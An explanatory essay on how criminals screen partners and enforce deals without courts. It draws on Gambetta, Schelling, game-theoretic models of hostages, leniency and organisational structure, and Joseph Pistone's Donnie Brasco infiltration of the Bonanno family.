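# How criminals identify and screen trustworthy partners

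## Why criminals cannot check each other's claims

Many crimes take more than one person. A burglar needs somebody to buy what he steals, and a smuggler needs a supplier and a distributor. Their partners may be lying about who they are, and criminals lack the legal protections that make it fairly safe for strangers to do business. Much of the modern discussion of how they manage starts from Diego Gambetta's *Codes of the Underworld* (2009). Gambetta, an Italian sociologist and authority on the Sicilian mafia, asked how people find and persuade partners when their business is illegal.

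### Business without advertisements, courts or references

A builder who wants work from strangers can advertise, show a licence, give references from former customers, and sign a contract that a court will enforce if he takes the deposit and disappears. Almost all of these steps would expose a criminal. Police can read an advertisement as easily as customers can. In *How Criminals Communicate*, a short essay on Gambetta's book, Justin Podur writes that a criminal has to reach possible partners without giving himself away to infiltrators or to ordinary people who might report him. No public body certifies the quality of a forger's passports. A court won't enforce a written agreement to divide stolen goods, and the document would be evidence against the people who signed it.

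Criminals also have trouble providing references. In *Reading People's Faces*, a review of the book for Reason, Katherine Mangu-Ward points out that most people happily give out their colleagues' phone numbers, but a criminal who advertises his past jobs and present associates may get himself killed. She adds that a gang can't hire a lawyer when somebody copies its emblem, as a company can with its trademark, so its only recourse is violence.

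Criminals do use word of mouth, but it works badly. The sociologist Paolo Campana writes in *A matter of mistrust*, an article for the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, that information about reputation travels with difficulty in the underworld and is often unreliable. People who know what a criminal has done usually have their own reasons to keep quiet, and a partner he cheated may be in prison or may not know who the next victim will be.

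Violence can partly substitute for a court. Campana grants that threats help to explain why criminals keep agreements, but he notes that violence also draws attention, disrupts the group's business and unsettles the remaining associates. Criminals can also have a mafia enforce their agreements, but Gambetta and Przepiorka (2019) note in *Sharing Compromising Information as a Cooperative Strategy* that the partners then give up control to somebody who may be more dangerous than either of them. Or a criminal can avoid strangers and work with relatives, whose characters he knows and whose homes he can find, but he has a limited number of them. In *Mafia Organizations*, Catino lists the trade-off between admitting family members and attracting the most skilful recruits among the puzzles of mafia recruitment. This trade-off is presumably harder for a small-time criminal with fewer relatives.

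Because criminals cannot check the people they deal with, police officers and thieves can both gain by posing as reliable partners. An officer who passes as a buyer or an accomplice can watch the offence happen and testify about it later. Police forces will go to some trouble to get an officer into that position. In one American counterfeiting case, undercover agents bought the ink, the supplies and the press. A man whose partner makes off with a bag of stolen jewellery cannot report the loss without explaining where the jewellery came from, so a thief has less to fear from the law when he robs criminals than when he robs anyone else.

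The police can also get inside criminal groups more cheaply by using informants, criminals who secretly give the authorities information about others, often in return for lighter treatment. Unlike an undercover officer, an informant has a real criminal past, so checking whether he has committed crimes will not expose him.

### Type and conduct

Whether a partner is trustworthy involves two separate questions, one about his *type* and one about his *conduct*. Type is what he already is, such as a real criminal or an agent, loyal or a cheat, able or not. A careful enough enquirer could in principle discover it at the time of the deal. Conduct is what he will do later, when cheating or informing would benefit him, and it depends partly on what he stands to gain or lose at that point.

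Gambetta and Przepiorka use a robbery as their standard example. Two strangers consider robbing a place together. The robbery goes ahead only if both agree, and chance decides which of them guards the money afterwards. The one guarding it can share it or run off with it.

Even if two men considering a robbery together each knew for certain that the other was not a police officer and had robbed before, this would settle only what was probably their biggest worry. Neither would have any more reason to believe that the man holding the money would share it. They do not expect to meet again, no court would hear the loser's complaint, and a robber who cared only for himself would keep everything. Both men can foresee this, so neither goes ahead.

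Gambetta and Przepiorka argue that two criminals who learn of each other's misdeeds will distrust each other more, because each now has evidence of what the other is capable of. When law-abiding people show evidence of their good deeds, it tells a stranger who they are and gives him a reason to rely on them, whereas whatever proves that a robber is not a policeman also proves that he takes other people's property.

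Knowing a partner's type helps to predict his conduct but does not settle it. Loyalty can be seen as part of a man's type, and if some people would keep their word whatever the temptation, and others could recognise them, knowing their type would be enough. But loyalty is far harder to establish than a past burglary. A cheat who is waiting for a big enough prize behaves exactly like a loyal man until the prize arrives, and someone who kept silent when he faced six months in prison may talk when he faces twenty years.

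Criminals also cannot rely on threats alone instead of finding out whether a partner is a real criminal. A threat to report a partner's crimes to the police frightens a real criminal but has little effect on an undercover officer whose superiors already know what he is doing.

### Signals, mimics and bonds

A *signal* is something a person does or shows so that others will believe a claim about him. Most signals are easy to produce. *Criminal ISO other criminals*, an extract from the first chapter of Gambetta's book, gives the examples of saying one is ready to deal and wearing dark glasses, neither of which proves anything. Gambetta quotes a professional thief who says that some people who speak underworld slang are "stool pigeons" (informants) and that some outsiders learn it. The outsiders are only pretending to be criminals, while the informants really are criminals and speak the slang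 fluently. A *costly signal* works better against outsiders because a false claimant would find it too costly to produce.

A *mimic* is someone who copies the signals of a type he does not belong to. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) drew on an earlier paper by Gambetta when it invited scholars to a workshop on deception in civil wars. The invitation names three parties to every episode of mimicry: the mimic, the model he copies, and the dupe he hopes to fool. It also explains why mimicry is so often a matter of identity. People can rarely observe a quality such as ruthlessness or reliability directly, so they recognise a person or group by some mark and recall the reputation that goes with it. A mimic can therefore benefit from a reputation that other people built by copying the mark, without having to imitate the quality.

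Criminals can protect themselves from deception by *screening*, which means setting a condition or test that separates genuine partners from mimics. The person screening chooses the test, whereas the newcomer chooses which signals to offer. Petti's *Book Review* (2010), published on the international politics blog The Duck of Minerva, gives an example from Gambetta. Criminals meet in places where other people would not care to go, so a person's presence there helps identify him as a criminal. Petti adds that this leaves out undercover police, whom Gambetta treats separately. An unpleasant bar keeps out the curious but is much less effective against police officers, who are paid to be there.

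Screeners invest more in detecting mimics as mimicry becomes common and the stakes rise, Krakowski reports in a note on *Fight, Flight, Mimic*, a later volume that applies Gambetta's ideas to civil wars, terrorism and organised crime. Mimicry in turn tends to be short-lived. A test that worked last year may therefore be out of date, or stricter than it now needs to be.

Signals and screening mostly help a criminal judge a partner's type. To trust a partner's conduct, he needs a *bond*, something the partner would lose by cheating, which makes the partner's promise believable. The idea in this form comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who in 1960 imagined a kidnapper who wants to free his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will identify him. The prisoner would gladly promise silence, but he would have no reason to keep that promise once free. Schelling's solution was for the prisoner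 to confess to an act that would expose him to blackmail or, if he had nothing to confess, to commit one in front of the kidnapper, so that each could ruin the other.

The kidnapper in this story has learned nothing reassuring about his prisoner's character. But even a prisoner who lies and hates him will keep quiet, because the prisoner has given him *compromising information*, evidence of a person's wrongdoing that would bring punishment if disclosed. If the prisoner talks, the kidnapper can disclose it. The police supply the punishment without knowing that they are helping to enforce a bargain, so people who cannot go to court can easily use this kind of bond.

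### What Gambetta's book rests on

Criminals interested Gambetta partly because they show what people in general do without institutions. In a passage that Petti quotes, he calls criminals' difficulties "magnified extreme versions" of problems that other people solve through institutions. The cases in his book include ancient Rome, Japanese gangs, Western prisons, and terrorist and paedophile rings. One part of the book covers costly signals, including criminal credentials, fights between prisoners and self-harm. The other covers conventional signals, such as nicknames and criminal trademarks, which are easy to fake unless somebody protects them. Schelling influenced the whole book, as Mangu-Ward notes and Gambetta acknowledges.

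Gambetta takes most of this material from memoirs, trial evidence and other scholars' fieldwork. One of the memoirs is by Joseph Pistone, an FBI agent who infiltrated the New York mafia. Some of the fieldwork is by Marek Kaminski, who was a sociology student in the 1980s when the communist authorities in Poland jailed him for political activity, and who studied the prison hierarchy from inside.

Sources like these can mislead. Memoirs come from unusual people, because an agent whom the gang exposes in his first week doesn't write a book, and neither does a thief whose partnerships all go smoothly. Mafiosi who testify for the state benefit from pleasing prosecutors, and retired ones who write memoirs benefit from selling copies. Stories also become exaggerated as people repeat them. According to Rutgers' review of *Prohibition Gangsters*, a history by Mappen, many writers have claimed that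 a "purge" among New York gangsters in 1930 and 1931 killed 60 people, but the record confirms only a few of the deaths. Campana accepts the general picture of criminals as suspicious of each other, but describes the testimony of Pistone and others like him as anecdotal.

Even accurate stories can show only that criminals sometimes use a device and that somebody found it convincing, not how often it fails, because nobody keeps count. They also don't always show that the criminal meant to send a signal. A prisoner may get a tattoo because he is bored, and an observer who already has a theory of signals will be tempted to see one in it.

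Gambetta partly tested the theory that prisoners fight to show others they are dangerous. If it is right, those who arrive without a violent record should fight more, since they have more to prove. Petti reports that the evidence Gambetta collected fits this prediction. Prison violence falls with age, and women, who are less violent than men outside and have fewer convictions for violence, become at least as violent as men once inside. The age finding is weak support, since young men also fight more outside prison. The finding about women is stronger, because the usual explanations would predict that women fight less than men, although women's and men's prisons also differ in other ways.

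In *Organized Crime and Trust*, von Lampe and Johansen (2004) also complained about the evidence, saying that the common picture of criminal networks as bound by trust lacked a thorough basis in either theory or data. Two decades later, Krakowski found that most contributors to *Fight, Flight, Mimic* still relied on anecdote. The exceptions were two attempts at systematic study, one on Italian terrorism and one on jihadist internet forums. Gambetta's book is best read as a source of well-argued hypotheses about why criminals behave as they do. Five of the devices it describes have drawn particular attention.

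Tattoos, especially on the face, help criminals judge a partner's type, because they badly damage the prospects of anyone who hopes to return to ordinary life. A prison record also helps them judge type, and third parties can confirm it. When a group has no knowledge of its own about a newcomer's type, it can rely on a known member to vouch for him and answer for him if he proves false. The group can also test the newcomer's commitment by demanding an act that a mimic could not or would not perform. If that act is a crime in front of witnesses, it also gives the group a hold on his later conduct. Exchanging compromising information affects conduct, because each partner can then have the other punished, which gives both a reason to keep their word.

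## Formal models of signals and bonds

Economists developed the theory of signals for ordinary markets. In the early 1970s, the American economist Michael Spence asked how employers could identify able workers when every applicant claims to be able. He argued that a degree can distinguish them, even if it teaches nothing useful for the job, as long as able people find it easier to get one. The better job must be worth the effort and expense of a degree to able applicants but not to the others.

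A gang can screen recruits with a signal only if a genuine criminal would lose less by sending it than he would gain from acceptance, and a mimic would lose more than he would gain. Suppose a drug crew makes every newcomer stand lookout for a year, almost unpaid, before it trusts him with anything. A local youth with no better offer gives up 20 and values membership at 50, so he agrees. A rival who wants to join and steal stock worth 50 would lose 80 by neglecting his own business for a year, so he stays away. If the crew cut the year to three months, the rival would lose only 20 and would join. If it demanded three years, the youth would lose 60 and would stay away too.

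The police are harder to keep out because they gain something different from membership. A force that hopes to convict the whole crew might value getting an officer in at 500, and it would pay him to stand on a corner for a year. To keep out a mimic, a signal must cost the mimic more than it would gain by getting in, which may be many times what membership is worth to a real recruit.

A signal can be expensive without separating real criminals from undercover police. A cash entry fee is the same for both, and the police have the larger budget. A crew needs a signal that is harder for an impostor to send than for a real criminal, and the obvious candidates are crimes that the law forbids an officer to commit.

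### Imperfect tests

Few tests sort people perfectly, so a gang needs to know how far a pass should change its opinion of a newcomer. It can work this out with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Suppose 5% of newcomers are agents, and 90% of genuine newcomers pass a test but only 10% of agents do. Out of 1,000 newcomers, 950 are genuine, and 855 of those pass. Of the 50 agents, 5 pass. The gang admits 860 people, and about 0.6% of them are agents.

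If the police learn what the test involves and prepare their officers so that 80% of agents pass, the gang admits 40 agents along with the same 855 genuine recruits, and agents make up 4.5% of those admitted. After testing a thousand people and turning away 95 genuine ones, the gang is hardly better off than if it had let everybody in, which would have made the share 5%.

The strength of the test depends on the ratio between the two pass rates, which is nine to one in the first case and nine to eight in the second. Informants have real criminal pasts, so a test of criminal experience has a ratio of one to one against them, and a pass should not change the gang's estimate.

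Whether 0.6% is low enough depends on how much the gang would lose from an arrest compared with what it earns from a deal. Working with a new recruit who passes the good test is profitable on average if the loss from an arrest is less than 171 times the earnings from the deal. The limit is about 21 times with the weak test and 19 times with no test. A gang that puts the loss at 100 times the earnings should therefore accept recruits who pass the good test, and refuse everyone if it doesn't have that test.

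Even with the good test, 95 of the 140 people who fail are genuine criminals, so a gang that attacked everyone who failed would mostly be attacking them. A second test of the same quality would reduce the share of agents among those admitted to less than 0.1%, but only if agents who passed the first test were no more likely than other agents to pass the second. I doubt that is true of the five who passed, since they are probably the best prepared.

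The gang also has no way of learning the pass rates, because it doesn't find out about the agents it admitted until the arrests.

### Hostages

Even a recruit who passes every test may cheat later, so a gang also needs some hold on his conduct. The example of the kidnapper and his prisoner comes from Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining*, which discusses why promises are hard to make. Schelling begins with the right to be sued, which textbooks list among the privileges of corporations. A firm that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money or win a contract, because its promises would not be binding. The prisoner likewise cannot make a binding promise until he gives his captor something to hold against him. Schelling adds in a footnote that people in an earlier age exchanged hostages.

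*Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub, 2009) models the use of hostages as a simple game. One player decides whether to trust the other, who then decides whether to honour that trust or abuse it. The second player gains more from abuse, so the first does not trust him and the deal falls through. The second player can change this by first handing over a hostage, meaning anything he values, which he loses if he abuses the trust. If the hostage is worth more to him than the extra profit from abuse, he will honour the trust. The first player can see this, so the deal goes ahead. The second player offers the hostage voluntarily because he gets no deal without it.

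A hostage can also reveal a player's type. Raub's example is an employee who buys a house near a new job. Someone who expects a better offer elsewhere weakens his bargaining position by moving, so loyal employees lose less by it. If only they move, the house signals loyalty. If the job is attractive enough, both kinds of employee may move. The employer then can't tell which kind he has hired, but the house still gives a disloyal employee a reason to stay. A confession could work for criminals in either way. Those planning to cheat might be unwilling to confess, or they might confess like everyone else and then have too much to lose by cheating.

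Hostages can also compensate the victim, but compromising information does this poorly. A robber whose partner ran off with the money can have him jailed but doesn't get the money back. Raub reports that in experiments compensation strongly affects whether people trust each other, which suggests that evidence of a crime may be a weaker bond in practice than the simple game implies.

The economist Oliver Williamson applied the idea to business in *Credible Commitments* (1983), which contrasts commitments, reciprocal acts that safeguard a relationship, with threats, which one side makes to gain an advantage. He finds both mainly where someone has made a specialised investment that can't be undone. Firms can usually go to court as well, whereas criminals may have to rely on the hostage alone.

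Gambetta and Przepiorka argue that compromising information makes a better hostage for criminals than a person does. Information is easier to move, hide and store, and a criminal has far more misdeeds to disclose than sons to hand over. It also makes a promise more credible, because the person making the promise bears the risk himself instead of passing it to a relative.

### When the threat of denunciation is enough

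A criminal who has given his partner evidence against himself loses by cheating only if the partner then denounces him. The bond therefore holds if the chance of denunciation multiplied by the added penalty exceeds the gain from cheating. Suppose a man could gain 20 by running off with the money, and the evidence would bring an added penalty of 100. The bond holds if the chance that his partner denounces him is above 0.2, so it can hold even if the partner would probably forgive him.

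But if the police would solve the old crime anyway with probability 0.9, the man already faces an expected penalty of 90, and denunciation would add at most 10. Cheating earns 20, so the bond fails. With these payoffs, the bond works only if the chance of independent discovery is below 0.8 when the partner is certain to denounce him, or below 0.6 when the partner is as likely as not to do so.

This is why Gambetta and Przepiorka describe the ideal enforcers as people who never go looking for offences but reliably punish the ones they hear about. A police force that solves most crimes unaided weakens these bonds, and so does one too lazy or corrupt to act on a tip. A crime for which a man has already served his sentence is also useless as a bond, even if it clearly shows his type, because disclosing it adds nothing to his punishment.

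### Going first, carrying out the threat, and getting the evidence back

Whoever confesses first gives his partner a hold over him and may get nothing in return. Some organisations make this imbalance permanent. Gambetta and Przepiorka mention Skull and Bones, a student society at Yale that requires novices to disclose a highly embarrassing secret. They note that one-sided disclosure is so risky that the rewards of joining must be high. Alternatively, both partners can disclose. The head of Ashley Madison, a dating site for married people, recommended this to his customers because a discreet affair needs "someone who's taking the same level of risk as you".

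Schelling proposed solving the problem of going first by splitting an exchange into small steps. If two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross provided the other does, each may be tempted to let the other pay first and then keep his own money. If they take turns making small contributions instead, neither risks more than one instalment. Two criminals could likewise begin with petty thefts and work up to serious crimes, stopping as soon as one of them held back. This protects each from a partner who takes without giving anything in return. It is much less useful against an undercover officer, who can trade invented confessions for real ones a little at a time.

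A threat to report a partner who cheats has to be believable. A robber who reports the robbery in which his partner cheated him also incriminates himself. He could instead report an older crime he took no part in, but if his partner has evidence against him too, the partner will probably use it. Schelling noticed that threats of mutual harm generally have this weakness, because the person making the threat has no incentive to carry it out, before or after the act it was meant to deter. One solution he considers is to seem too vengeful to care about one's own losses, which he thinks is probably easiest for people who really are vengeful. A bad temper may therefore help a criminal make believable threats, at least if others can see it.

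Evidence also differs from a human hostage in that its return can't be verified. A man who gets his brother back from a rival knows that the rival no longer has him, but he can't know that his partner has destroyed every copy of a photograph. Raub counts the risk that a partner keeps the hostage among the costs of offering one. A permanent hold suits both sides when the purpose is silence, as with the kidnapper. But when the purpose is to share out one night's takings, a partner who keeps the evidence can use it for blackmail years later. Holding evidence on each other discourages this, but the two holds may not stay equal. A man who has become a city councillor has much more to lose from the exposure of an old burglary than a former partner who is still a burglar.

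A bond can also be too big, because secrets can get out by accident. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the evidence reaches the police even though both partners behave. Someone who expects to earn 15 from a deal would accept a penalty of 100, an average loss of 10, but not a penalty of 200, an average loss of 20. In Raub's model, such an upper limit appears only when an honest player can lose his hostage through bad luck.

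### How leniency can help criminals

Police and prosecutors often offer leniency, a reduced punishment or none, to criminals who report themselves and help convict their partners. They do this to make partners distrust each other. Leniency can also have the opposite effect, as Buccirossi and Spagnolo (2005) showed in *Leniency Policies and Illegal Transactions* with a model of a single corrupt deal.

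In one model, an entrepreneur pays an official a bribe in advance for an illegal favour. They don't expect to deal again, and the official would rather keep the money and do nothing. Before they start, they can create hard evidence of the agreement, such as a signed paper, and each keep a copy. This is dangerous because an audit may find it. Without the evidence, nobody can convict them and neither can threaten the other.

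In an invented numerical example of the model, the favour is worth 100 to the entrepreneur and the bribe is 40. An audit finds the evidence with probability 0.2, and the state then confiscates whatever each has gained and fines each of them 50. Without leniency, an entrepreneur whom the official has cheated will keep quiet, because reporting him brings a certain fine of 50, while silence brings an expected fine of only 10. The official can predict this, so he would take the bribe and do nothing, and she therefore never pays it.

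Suppose the state cuts the fine to 5 for anyone who reports the deal. Reporting costs the entrepreneur 5 and silence costs her 10, so she would report the official if he cheated. He can expect 22 if he does the favour, after allowing for the audit. If he cheats, he loses the bribe and pays a fine of 50, and if he reports the deal himself, he loses the bribe and pays 5. So he does the favour, and she does not report him, because she would lose the 100. The leniency policy makes possible a deal that would have collapsed without it, and that would also have collapsed if there had been no police.

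Buccirossi and Spagnolo show that this can happen whenever a moderate policy, which reduces or cancels fines without paying rewards, makes the fine for reporting smaller than the fine a silent partner would expect. Splitting the bribe into instalments, like Schelling's small steps, doesn't help the partners escape this condition, because in a one-off deal any instalment scheme that works would also work with the whole bribe paid either before or after the favour.

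A large enough reward removes the side effect. In the example, the most the entrepreneur would pay is 70, and a bribe of that size is worth 46 to the official after allowing for the audit. If the state paid him more than 46 for reporting, he would take any bribe and report it, so she would never offer one. Buccirossi and Spagnolo think governments seldom pay such rewards because many people consider it immoral to reward lawbreakers.

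The details of the policy matter as much as its generosity. The state in this model confiscates the bribe even from an official who reports himself. If it let the first informer keep his money and escape the fine, the official would do best to take the 40 and inform, and the evidence would not hold anyone to the deal. When two partners hold evidence against each other, leniency for the first to inform also gives each a reason to inform quickly once he suspects that the other is about to.

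The model shows that criminals could exploit leniency, but it assumes that they know the odds of an audit and the terms of leniency. Real offenders usually have to guess at both, and they may reasonably doubt that a prosecutor will keep his side of the deal. Buccirossi and Spagnolo expect that uncertainty and judicial mistakes would change the range of policies that criminals could exploit, but would not eliminate it.

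### How much members should know about each other

If one member of a criminal group has information that gives him a hold over another, the police can get it from him. *How to Organize Crime* (Baccara and Bar-Isaac 2008) analyses the resulting trade-off. Spreading information widely through a criminal organisation strengthens trust among its members and so makes it more efficient, but also makes it more vulnerable to the authorities. The paper derives the best way to distribute information and finds that the trade-off can explain both hierarchies and cells, which are small units whose members know little about the rest of the organisation.

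Suppose each member of a gang of six has a one in ten chance of arrest, and anyone arrested gives the police all the evidence he holds. If everyone holds evidence on everyone else, a single arrest leads to the conviction of all six, and the police convict 2.8 members on average. If the gang splits into three pairs, and members hold evidence only on their own partner, the average falls to 1.1. Each member still has somebody who could punish him for cheating, but that person now has to be willing to act on behalf of the others.

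A hierarchy may do better still. Suppose a boss holds evidence on the other five members, who hold none on him or on each other, and he is careful enough to have only a one in fifty chance of arrest. The police then convict about 0.6 members on average, hardly more than if nobody held any evidence. But nothing binds the boss, so his subordinates need some other reason to trust him.

The hierarchy also affects whom the police should target. Raising the boss's chance of arrest from one in fifty to one in ten increases the average number of convictions by 0.44, while the same increase for one of his subordinates adds only 0.08. Baccara and Bar-Isaac therefore ask how the authorities should direct their detection efforts, given that the organisation has chosen its structure with the police in mind.

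## Vouching and tests of commitment in infiltrated groups

In the late 1970s, members of the Bonanno family, a New York mafia family, vouched for Joseph Pistone, an undercover FBI agent posing as a jewel thief named Donnie Brasco. Gambetta draws on Pistone's memoir. In *Testimony of Joseph D. Pistone, Former Special Agent, Federal Bureau of Investigation*, Pistone (1988) told a Senate subcommittee how the family came to accept him and what happened after it learned he was an agent.

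### Donnie Brasco

Pistone joined the FBI in 1969. The bureau chose him for his first long undercover job, infiltrating a ring that stole vehicles to order, partly because he could drive heavy trucks and bulldozers. The authorities arrested all 30 members of the ring in February 1976. That September the FBI sent him out again, for an expected six months, with a carefully prepared cover story as a small-time but successful jewel thief and burglar. His targets were fences, the dealers who bought the loads of hijacked trucks. He never reached them, but he got to know members of the Colombo family and then of the Bonanno family, which he infiltrated much more deeply.

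When a senator asked why the mafia had accepted him, Pistone answered that he was Italian and had grown up in a large city knowing mafia men, so he did not find them intimidating. He added that he had no wish to reform anybody. He therefore had to fake little that the Bonannos could observe besides his occupation. This is his own explanation, however, and other agents with the same advantages may have failed and never testified about it.

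A mafia soldier, the lowest rank of full member, could "claim" an outsider, who then worked for that soldier's crew and needed permission to work with anyone else. Pistone had to report every day and get approval for every theft. He worked under a soldier, Benjamin Ruggiero, who became his business partner, and he grew close to a captain, Dominick Napolitano. Through them he rose until the family proposed him for full membership, which he expected to receive in December 1981.

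The FBI ended the operation that July. In May, Napolitano's faction had murdered three captains in its fight with another faction for control of the family. Bruno Indelicato, the son of one of them, survived because he missed the meeting, and Napolitano ordered Pistone to kill him. Pistone went to Miami with another member to look for him. The FBI planned to arrest Indelicato for his own protection if they found him, but they didn't. Pistone wanted to stay until December because he thought the induction of an FBI agent would devastate the mafia, but his superiors overruled him. He told the senators he had been Donnie Brasco for almost six years, though the dates he gave come to a little under five.

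Pistone testified in more than ten trials, and he credited the operation with over 200 indictments and over 100 convictions. The mafia also punished the men who had trusted him. It killed Napolitano 17 days after the disclosure and ordered Ruggiero's death, but the FBI arrested Ruggiero on the day he was due to die. Pistone also listed Tony Mira among the dead but didn't tell the senators what part Mira had played.

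### The rule against asking questions

Mafia families divide themselves into crews, and Pistone said a member of one crew might not know who belonged to another. Some people he worked closely with for years told him only their nicknames. Anyone who asked who the others were or what they were doing came under suspicion, since only a police officer or an informant seemed likely to want to know.

The rule limits how much any one informant can tell the police, the benefit of ignorance that Baccara and Bar-Isaac analysed. It made Pistone's work harder, because he could not ask for the evidence he needed, but he told the senators that it also helped his cover to last. A member who doubted Donnie Brasco and asked about his earlier burglaries would have been breaking the rule himself. The family therefore depended heavily on what the man who had claimed Pistone knew about him.

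The rule against asking questions also gave less protection than it seemed to, because it did little to stop members from volunteering information to friends, and an infiltrator who lasts long enough will make friends. Ruggiero spent hours, unprompted, explaining to Pistone how members and associates should behave and complaining about those who fell short. Pistone went on to work with mafia groups in Milwaukee and Florida.

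### What a voucher's word is worth

A group has two reasons to believe a member who vouches for a newcomer. He knows the newcomer better than the others do, and he will suffer if he is wrong. The group needs both, because a member with nothing to lose could take money to recommend a man he has known for 20 years. If he met the man only last month, he could misjudge him even though he would be killed for the mistake.

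Members are careful about whom they recommend because they can be killed if the newcomer turns out to be an agent. Suppose a voucher would gain 10 from a newcomer, agent or not, and values his own life at 1,000. If he thinks the family always discovers agents eventually, he will vouch only when he puts the chance that the newcomer is an agent below 1 in 100. When he vouches, the others can therefore infer that he is at least 99% sure of the newcomer. If he thinks half of all agents go undetected, the limit doubles to 2 in 100.

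The risk a voucher should accept also depends on how much money the newcomer brings in. If the newcomer would earn him 100 instead of 10, the voucher should accept a risk of up to 1 in 10, so his word guarantees much less. The family should therefore be most doubtful of vouching when the newcomer is a good earner, although that is also when everybody else would most like to believe it.

A member's standing depended mainly on how much money he brought in, so a capable associate like Pistone improved the standing of the men above him. Ruggiero decided how much of the profits Pistone received and, as Pistone put it, was "kind of a leech" who kept Pistone's share. Pistone also borrowed money from the family through Ruggiero and Napolitano to finance gambling and illegal lending near Tampa. The interest was 2% a week, more than the whole loan over a year. Pistone could also travel, while many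 members struggled to get around outside New York, and he had to teach a 49-year-old how to book a flight.

Members were also used to deceiving their superiors about money. They owed the man above them a share of every theft, so according to Pistone a crew that had stolen $200,000 would report $150,000 and keep the rest. Men who did this could also exaggerate how long they had known a profitable newcomer, at least if they expected no trouble from him.

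There is no sign that Ruggiero or Napolitano lied about Pistone, and they seem to have sincerely trusted him. A voucher's stake shows how confident he is, but it does not protect the group if he is sincerely mistaken, and an infiltrator's job is to create false confidence. Pistone told the senators that a Cuban banker backed out of arranging a cocaine deal because he was afraid of Pistone, who he thought had "the eyes of a killer". Ruggiero, who by Pistone's account had killed 28 people, was sitting next to Pistone at the time.

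Punishing vouchers with death can also discourage them from reporting later suspicions. A member who reported a man he had vouched for would be admitting to an offence punishable by death, so he may do better to keep quiet or get rid of the man without explaining why. A milder penalty, such as a fine or a loss of rank, would make members less careful before vouching but more willing to admit a mistake afterwards. A death sentence also gives a voucher an obvious reason to consider cooperating with the police if they can protect him. The FBI, for example, arrested Ruggiero to save his life.

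### Two vouchers and fifteen years

Pistone told the Senate that the New York families had changed their rules because of him. A candidate for membership would again have to kill somebody, a requirement the families had dropped. Two members, instead of one, would have to vouch for the candidate with their lives, and both would have to say they had known him since childhood, or at least for 15 to 20 years.

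He was reporting this secondhand. In his prepared statement he introduced the new rules with "I understand that", and he later gave the source as "what we understand from informants". He had been away from the families for almost seven years, and an agent has some incentive to believe his work frightened the mafia. Even if the informants were accurate, they may have known only what bosses announced, which isn't necessarily what crews did.

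The official record is the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Organized crime* (1988), published as hearing 100-906, which covers five days of hearings that April in 1,255 pages. The American Mafia, a history website, names Pistone among the witnesses whose testimony the volume contains, and the text is also on a private site, AmericanMafia.com. The volume is good evidence of what Pistone said under questioning, but an informant's report of the rule is still not direct knowledge of it.

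If the families did adopt the rule, the second voucher was probably its least useful part. A second opinion adds much only if it is independent of the first. Ruggiero and Napolitano belonged to the same faction and knew Donnie Brasco by the same invented past, so both could presumably have vouched for him in good faith. Each might even have checked less because he trusted the other's judgement.

The FBI would have found it far harder to get around a requirement of long acquaintance. Someone who in 1981 had known Pistone for 15 years would have met him in 1966, three years before he became an agent, so nobody could honestly claim to have known him under his cover identity for that long. A voucher could still lie, but lying would be riskier for him than making an honest mistake, because other people from the same neighbourhood might remember otherwise.

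The rule leaves a group with fewer recruits to choose from. Pistone said that members typically grew up around the mafia in their own neighbourhoods, often with a father, uncle or cousin in it, so the rule might exclude few of the usual candidates. But it would exclude able strangers, such as a good jewel thief from elsewhere. Catino noted a narrower version of this trade-off, between relatives and skilled recruits. Pistone also believed that there was a large pool of potential members, and a group with plenty of applicants can turn away some genuine ones without running short.

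The rule would do almost nothing against informants. A childhood friend who starts talking to the police after an arrest really has known his vouchers for 20 years, and he may also have killed someone. Pistone's evidence illustrates this, since the FBI had learned about the new precautions from informants.

### Inviting a newcomer to commit a crime

The other part of the reported rule, the killing, is a *test of commitment*. By Pistone's account, the Bonannos were about to admit him, an FBI agent who had not killed anybody. If they had insisted on a murder first, the FBI would have had to withdraw him.

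Milder tests are common. Criminals try to expose suspected agents by inviting them to break the law, according to Joh's *Breaking the Law to Enforce It* (2009), an article on crimes that undercover police commit as part of their work. A reluctant newcomer arouses suspicion, and criminals can exclude possible infiltrators by refusing to tolerate companions who only watch. Joh cites a 1997 New York Times report on drug dealers who forced undercover officers to take drugs.

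Tests of commitment depend on criminals being willing to do things that police officers may not. An Ohio court accepted in 1972 that an agent investigating the drug trade may smoke marijuana to look convincing. After that ruling, a dealer in Ohio who watched a customer smoke had less reason to believe that the customer was not an agent.

Refusing to take part is also weak evidence that a newcomer is an undercover officer. Plenty of burglars don't use drugs, and many would refuse to kill anyone. A test that no officer could pass may therefore exclude most of the people a gang wants. This matters less to a mafia family, which needs some members who can kill, than to a burglary crew, which needs people who can break in quietly.

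The police can also exploit criminals' expectations about tests of commitment. Joh describes a Royal Canadian Mounted Police operation in which officers posed as an entire criminal organisation and recruited a suspect. They then pressed him to confess to the crime they were investigating, saying that the "boss" required complete honesty. The suspect may have taken this for an ordinary condition of entry, the kind of disclosure that criminals use to bind each other. A newcomer therefore needs to check the group just as the group checks him, but he is usually in a worse position to do so.

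### Crimes that American police may commit

Most American undercover officers face little legal risk when they commit crimes as part of their work. Joh explains that an officer sometimes lacks the intent the offence requires, for instance because he is only pretending to sell drugs. In other cases he can rely on the public authority defence, which every American jurisdiction recognises. It justifies otherwise criminal conduct that his superiors authorised and that was necessary for law enforcement. Courts have hardly tested its limits, because prosecutors almost never charge undercover officers. In one Illinois operation, prosecutors gave the officers letters in advance promising not to charge them.

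Defendants who complain about police crimes rarely succeed. The entrapment defence depends mainly on whether the defendant was already inclined to commit the offence, and courts seldom find police misconduct outrageous enough to bar a conviction. Some judges have suggested a limit on what police may do. In a 1973 case that Joh quotes, Judge Friendly called it "unthinkable" for government agents to instigate robberies and beatings merely to gather evidence against a gang.

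The clearest American rules are internal ones for the FBI. According to Joh, the government first formalised them after intense scrutiny of ABSCAM, a sting in which an FBI informant claimed to represent two invented Arab sheikhs and tried to influence public officials. *Attorney General's Guidelines on FBI Undercover Operations* (Civiletti, 1981) required headquarters to authorise operations that carried a substantial risk of violence or in which agents might take part in crimes. The guidelines date from 5 January 1981, late in Pistone's time undercover, and were in force when Napolitano ordered him to kill Indelicato.

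A later version, the Department of Justice's *The Attorney General's Guidelines on Federal Bureau of Investigation Undercover Operations* (2002), permits an agent to take part in a crime to get necessary evidence that he can't reasonably get otherwise, to establish or protect his cover, or to prevent death or serious injury. Allowing crimes to protect a cover amounts to official recognition that criminals set tests. An agent needs higher-level approval for more serious crimes.

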